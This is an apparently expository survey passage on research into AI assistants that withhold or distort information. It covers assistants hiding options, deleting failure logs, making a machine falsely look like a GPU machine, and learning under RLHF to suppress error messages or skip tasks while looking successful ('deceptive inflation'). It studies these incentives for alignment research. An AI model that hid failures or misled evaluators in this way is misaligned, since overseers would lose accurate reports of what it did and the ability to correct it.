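| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, and the game is worth 1. If she can see the whole number, the best assistant runs type A code at once and asks only about type B, and the game is worth about 1.33.

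This happens because her new knowledge makes her answers worse for type A code. Without knowing the type, she would refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −2, and approve on version 1.1, where it is 0.5. Those answers are right for type B but wrong for type A, which gains 1 on version 1.0 and loses 2 on version 1.1. So asking her about type A code would be worth about 0.33, compared with about 0.67 for running it at once.

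Taking information away from the assistant can also make it ask less often. Giving the person or the assistant more information never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies, but it doesn't reliably make the assistant defer.

The obvious remedy is to let the assistant tell her what it knows. In the original file game, if the assistant could tell her in one message which code it has, she could decide correctly in all four cases. The assistant could then always ask, and the game would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer if it can report everything it has observed. When she can report all her own observations, the assistant never needs to defer.

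The guarantee fails when the assistant can report only part of what it knows. However many messages the assistant can choose from, there is a game in which adding one more changes the best assistant from always asking to almost never asking. The extra message allows a better joint plan, which happens to involve less asking. A coding agent that has read a whole codebase, for example, can report only part of what it knows because nobody has time to read it all.

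These games have only one round, and asking takes none of the person's time. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such payoffs arise in real life. But the examples don't depend on the person inferring anything from the assistant's behaviour. In the original file game, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern, but she gives the same answers if she doesn't. When people don't make such inferences, giving them more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant has a reason to keep them less informed.

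### Hiding options to pass on what it knows

Emmons and colleagues study how an assistant with exactly the person's goals might limit what she sees. They define observation interference as taking an action when another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but leave her better informed. One view leaves her better informed than another if she could reproduce the second by discarding or scrambling part of the first, but not the reverse.

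An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person sees. Suppose it is installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, on a remote machine with logging turned off. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, she would lose 0.5 on average by running it, so she doesn't. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gains 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which lets her see when the installation has failed.

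This changes when the assistant knows something the person doesn't. In another example, the person asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Only some of them work with her other software, and the assistant knows which but can't tell her. It can, however, remove versions from the list, so the best assistant removes the incompatible ones and she picks from the rest. If only one of four versions worked, picking at random from the full list would succeed a quarter of the time, while picking from the shortened list would always succeed.

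This incentive remains even when both sides play perfectly, but letting the assistant communicate with the person removes it. The assistant could show her the full list and say which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that when such communication is unlimited, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. They still expect the problem to arise in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

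She can do better with a shorter list, which seems to contradict a standard theorem that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off. Whether the short list gives her less information depends on what she knows about the assistant's policy. If she knows only that some versions are missing, the short list contains less information than the full one. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she also learns from the short list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list.

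Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which applies to whole policies and counts what the person can infer from knowing the assistant's policy. They prove that there is always a best pair of policies with no interference in this sense. This extends the theorem about free information to a person and an assistant who share a goal.

### Hiding options to find out what she wants

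An assistant can also interfere to learn about the person's preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around GPUs or CPUs, and a little about whether its CPU is made by AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference, and later it will have to choose a machine for her by itself.

Both machines on offer today have ordinary processors, so if the assistant showed them accurately, her choice would reveal only which brand she likes. The assistant can instead hide the brands, make one machine look like a graphics machine, and see which she picks. If the right kind of machine is worth 10 to her and the right brand 1, hiding the brands loses her 0.5 on average today. Knowing which kind she prefers gains her 5 on average later, because the assistant would otherwise have to guess.

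This happens because she picks whichever option looks best at the time. In principle she could play the game better by using her choice as a code, for example picking the left-hand machine to signal that she prefers graphics processors. The assistant would then have no reason to alter the display. But the two would have to agree on the code in advance, and she might have to accept her less preferred brand to send the signal.

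A simpler solution is to let her tell the assistant what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues prove that if each side can send the other unlimited messages, there is a best pair of policies in which she chooses naturally and the assistant hides nothing. Messages from the assistant alone wouldn't be enough, because the missing information is hers. They defend the example, in which the assistant doesn't ask, by arguing that an assistant with many decisions to make would be a nuisance if it asked about each one. But one general question about graphics processors would bother her less than a false display, and she would be less likely to feel tricked.

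### Hiding detail to make a choice easier

The third incentive comes from the person's own mistakes, and it can arise even when neither side has private information. For example, she has to choose between two flags, or settings, for a command she is about to run. One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, where she can read which flag is better and by how much, or a short summary that lists only the better flag.

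A perfectly rational person would do equally well with the full manual or the summary. A person who follows the Boltzmann model makes fewer mistakes when the difference in value is larger. With β = 1 and the full manual, she picks the better flag 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average value of 3.86. With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4, picks it 98% of the time and averages 3.93. The assistant therefore shows her the summary.

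Emmons and colleagues explain that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include its length. The summary does better only because it evens out the stakes, and whether that helps depends on β, which measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0.1 the full manual is better, with an average of 2.60 against 2.39 for the summary. The averages are equal at a β of about 0.77. An assistant that overestimated β could therefore hide the manual from someone who would have done better with it.

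In an experiment, Emmons and colleagues measured how much it helps to hide options when the person and the assistant each know something useful. A simulated person chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1, and she sees only the first. The assistant sees the second number for some of the products and can hide products from her. Hiding a product with a low second number steers her away from it, but she then can't choose it even if its first number is high.

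The experiment ran each setting 30,000 times with a simulated person. When the assistant had no private information, every extra product it hid lowered the average reward. The more second numbers the assistant could see, the more products it was best to hide. When it could see two and β was 0.01, so that the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products and leave her no choice. As β rose, hiding that many left more of her useful knowledge unused. The simulated person never drew conclusions from what was missing.

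### Knowing the assistant's policy

An assistant can interfere without giving anyone false beliefs. Suppose it reports successful installations and deletes the messages about failed ones. A person who knows that it always tries to install the software and that it deletes messages about failures will infer from an empty log that the installation failed. If it sometimes doesn't try, she will be less certain, but her probabilities can still be calibrated, meaning that things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Emmons and colleagues therefore call this interference rather than deception.

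If the assistant's developers keep updating it, the person also needs to know how its policy changes. If last month's version logged its failures and this month's doesn't, someone who doesn't know about the change will take an empty log to mean that nothing went wrong.

### Training on what the evaluator can see

Misreading an empty log does more damage when the person's reactions are used to train the assistant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback for evaluators who see only part of what the assistant did. The evaluator compares two attempts at a task and picks the one she thinks is better. Standard training assumes that she saw everything, so it learns

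$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Here s is everything that happened, O(s) is the part the person saw, and B is her belief about what happened given that part. G is the true value of an attempt, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is how good it looks to her. With unlimited comparisons, training rewards the assistant for work that looks good to her.

In one example, the assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now install CUDA, which works half the time. Success is worth 10, and a failure with the error message shown is worth −5. A failure with the message suppressed is worth −6, because the person dislikes having errors hidden from her. On average, installing with errors shown is worth 2.5, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 2.

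If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried. She therefore rates a hidden failure at −3, the average of −6 and 0. Suppressing errors looks worth 3.5, and the assistant learns to do it. She would have to assign a hidden failure a probability above 5/6 for honest logging to score higher.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does, and she overestimates its results by more. In the opposite error, overjustification, the assistant makes her underestimate its work less but gives up some of the true value to do so. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

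Their software example of overjustification involves NumPy, a Python package. A normal installation prints nothing if it succeeds. The assistant can turn on detailed logging to show that it succeeded, but the evaluator dislikes long logs. Success is worth 5, or 4 with a long log, and failure is worth −1. Success and failure are equally likely. When NumPy doesn't appear in the log, a trusting evaluator gives a 0.9 probability to a quiet success, and a sceptical one gives it 0.1. The table shows how each option looks to these two evaluators.

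| What the assistant does | True value | Looks to the trusting evaluator | Looks to the sceptical evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The sceptical evaluator trains the assistant to produce long logs that she doesn't want, while the trusting one trains it to skip the job, because she credits it with work it never did. Greater suspicion would have prevented the hidden CUDA errors, but in this case it only replaces one bad policy with another.

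Lang and colleagues prove that if training selects a policy that isn't truly best over one that is, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This holds in their model when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. An evaluator who knew exactly which policy she was rating and reasoned perfectly would avoid both errors, because she could calculate the policy's average value and give correct feedback without looking at the log.

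### When a model of her view is enough

Developers might do better by telling the learning system what the evaluator can see and what she concludes from it. In the NumPy example, this lets the system recover the true values. Only a quiet success and skipping the job look the same to her. Because rewards add up step by step, the system can work out the value of skipping from cases she sees clearly. If the trusting evaluator rates the unclear log 4.5 higher than skipping and gives a quiet success a probability of 0.9, a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 more than skipping.

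In the CUDA example, her feedback still fits more than one reward function. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the assistant can learn only an average of the two outcomes' values from her ratings. A reward function that greatly favours success with errors suppressed fits her feedback perfectly if it penalises ordinary success enough to keep that average the same. An assistant that learned this function would go on hiding errors even though its model of her was correct.

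Lang and colleagues characterise the ambiguity exactly. Adding a function G′ to the true values leaves the person's feedback unchanged if G′ averages to zero under each of her possible beliefs. If zero is the only such G′ that can arise from rewards for individual states, her feedback determines the true values up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

One study compared ordinary training with training that modelled what a simulated evaluator could see, using two examples with two settings each. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Modelling the evaluator's view found it in three of the four cases, but in one of those the feedback was still ambiguous, and the study attributes that success to luck.

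The model of her beliefs will never be exactly right. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred values. An error about her belief matters more when she believes something less. In the NumPy example, assuming 0.8 when the truth is 0.9 gives 4.5 / 0.8, or about 5.6 instead of 5. For the sceptical evaluator, assuming 0.05 when the truth is 0.1 gives 0.5 / 0.05, or 10 instead of 5.

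### Learning from what she thinks she saw

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole, rather than assigning a probability to every possible course of events. An evaluator's rating is the sum of the features she believes are present, each weighted by how much she likes it. The true value is the same weighted sum, taken over the features that are actually present.

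In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, blocking the view, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and approved. A system with an accurate model of the evaluators' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping the ball rather than to blocking the view.

The same idea applies to code. Suppose an evaluator gives a program a rating of 1 because it is valid, but misses a security hole in it. If she never notices a hole in any program, her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes them. A reward function that favours security holes then fits her feedback as well as the true one does.

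Suppose she also rates a valid program where she does spot a hole, and gives it −3. Since validity is worth 1 to her, a hole must be worth −4. An assistant that knows she missed the first hole can correct that program's value from 1 to −3. An assistant that assumes she saw both holes has two different ratings for the same features. If it knows that validity is worth 1 and averages the two ratings, it values a hole at only −2.

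Lang and Forré prove that the person's feedback is enough to infer what she wants if the true features of everything the assistant might do can be built by adding and subtracting combinations of features she believes she has seen. She can miss a kind of problem most of the time, as long as she sometimes notices it and the assistant knows when she does.

Nobody has a full list of an evaluator's features and beliefs, so they also show that a less exact model can work. It must be able to represent every pairing of true values and feedback that the correct model allows, and the evaluator's feedback, interpreted with this model, must still leave no ambiguity about her values.

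They suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations. One copy of the AI model would represent what really happened. Another, perhaps prompted to think like a typical evaluator or taken from an earlier stage of training, would represent what she believes happened. Developers would find weights that predict her ratings from the second copy's representations, then apply those weights to the first copy's.

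Lang and Forré haven't tested this, and they call matching the second copy to her beliefs the most speculative step. A model can imitate what a person says without representing the situation internally the way the person does. If the second copy recognised a security hole that she had missed, the system would treat her approval as approval of the hole.
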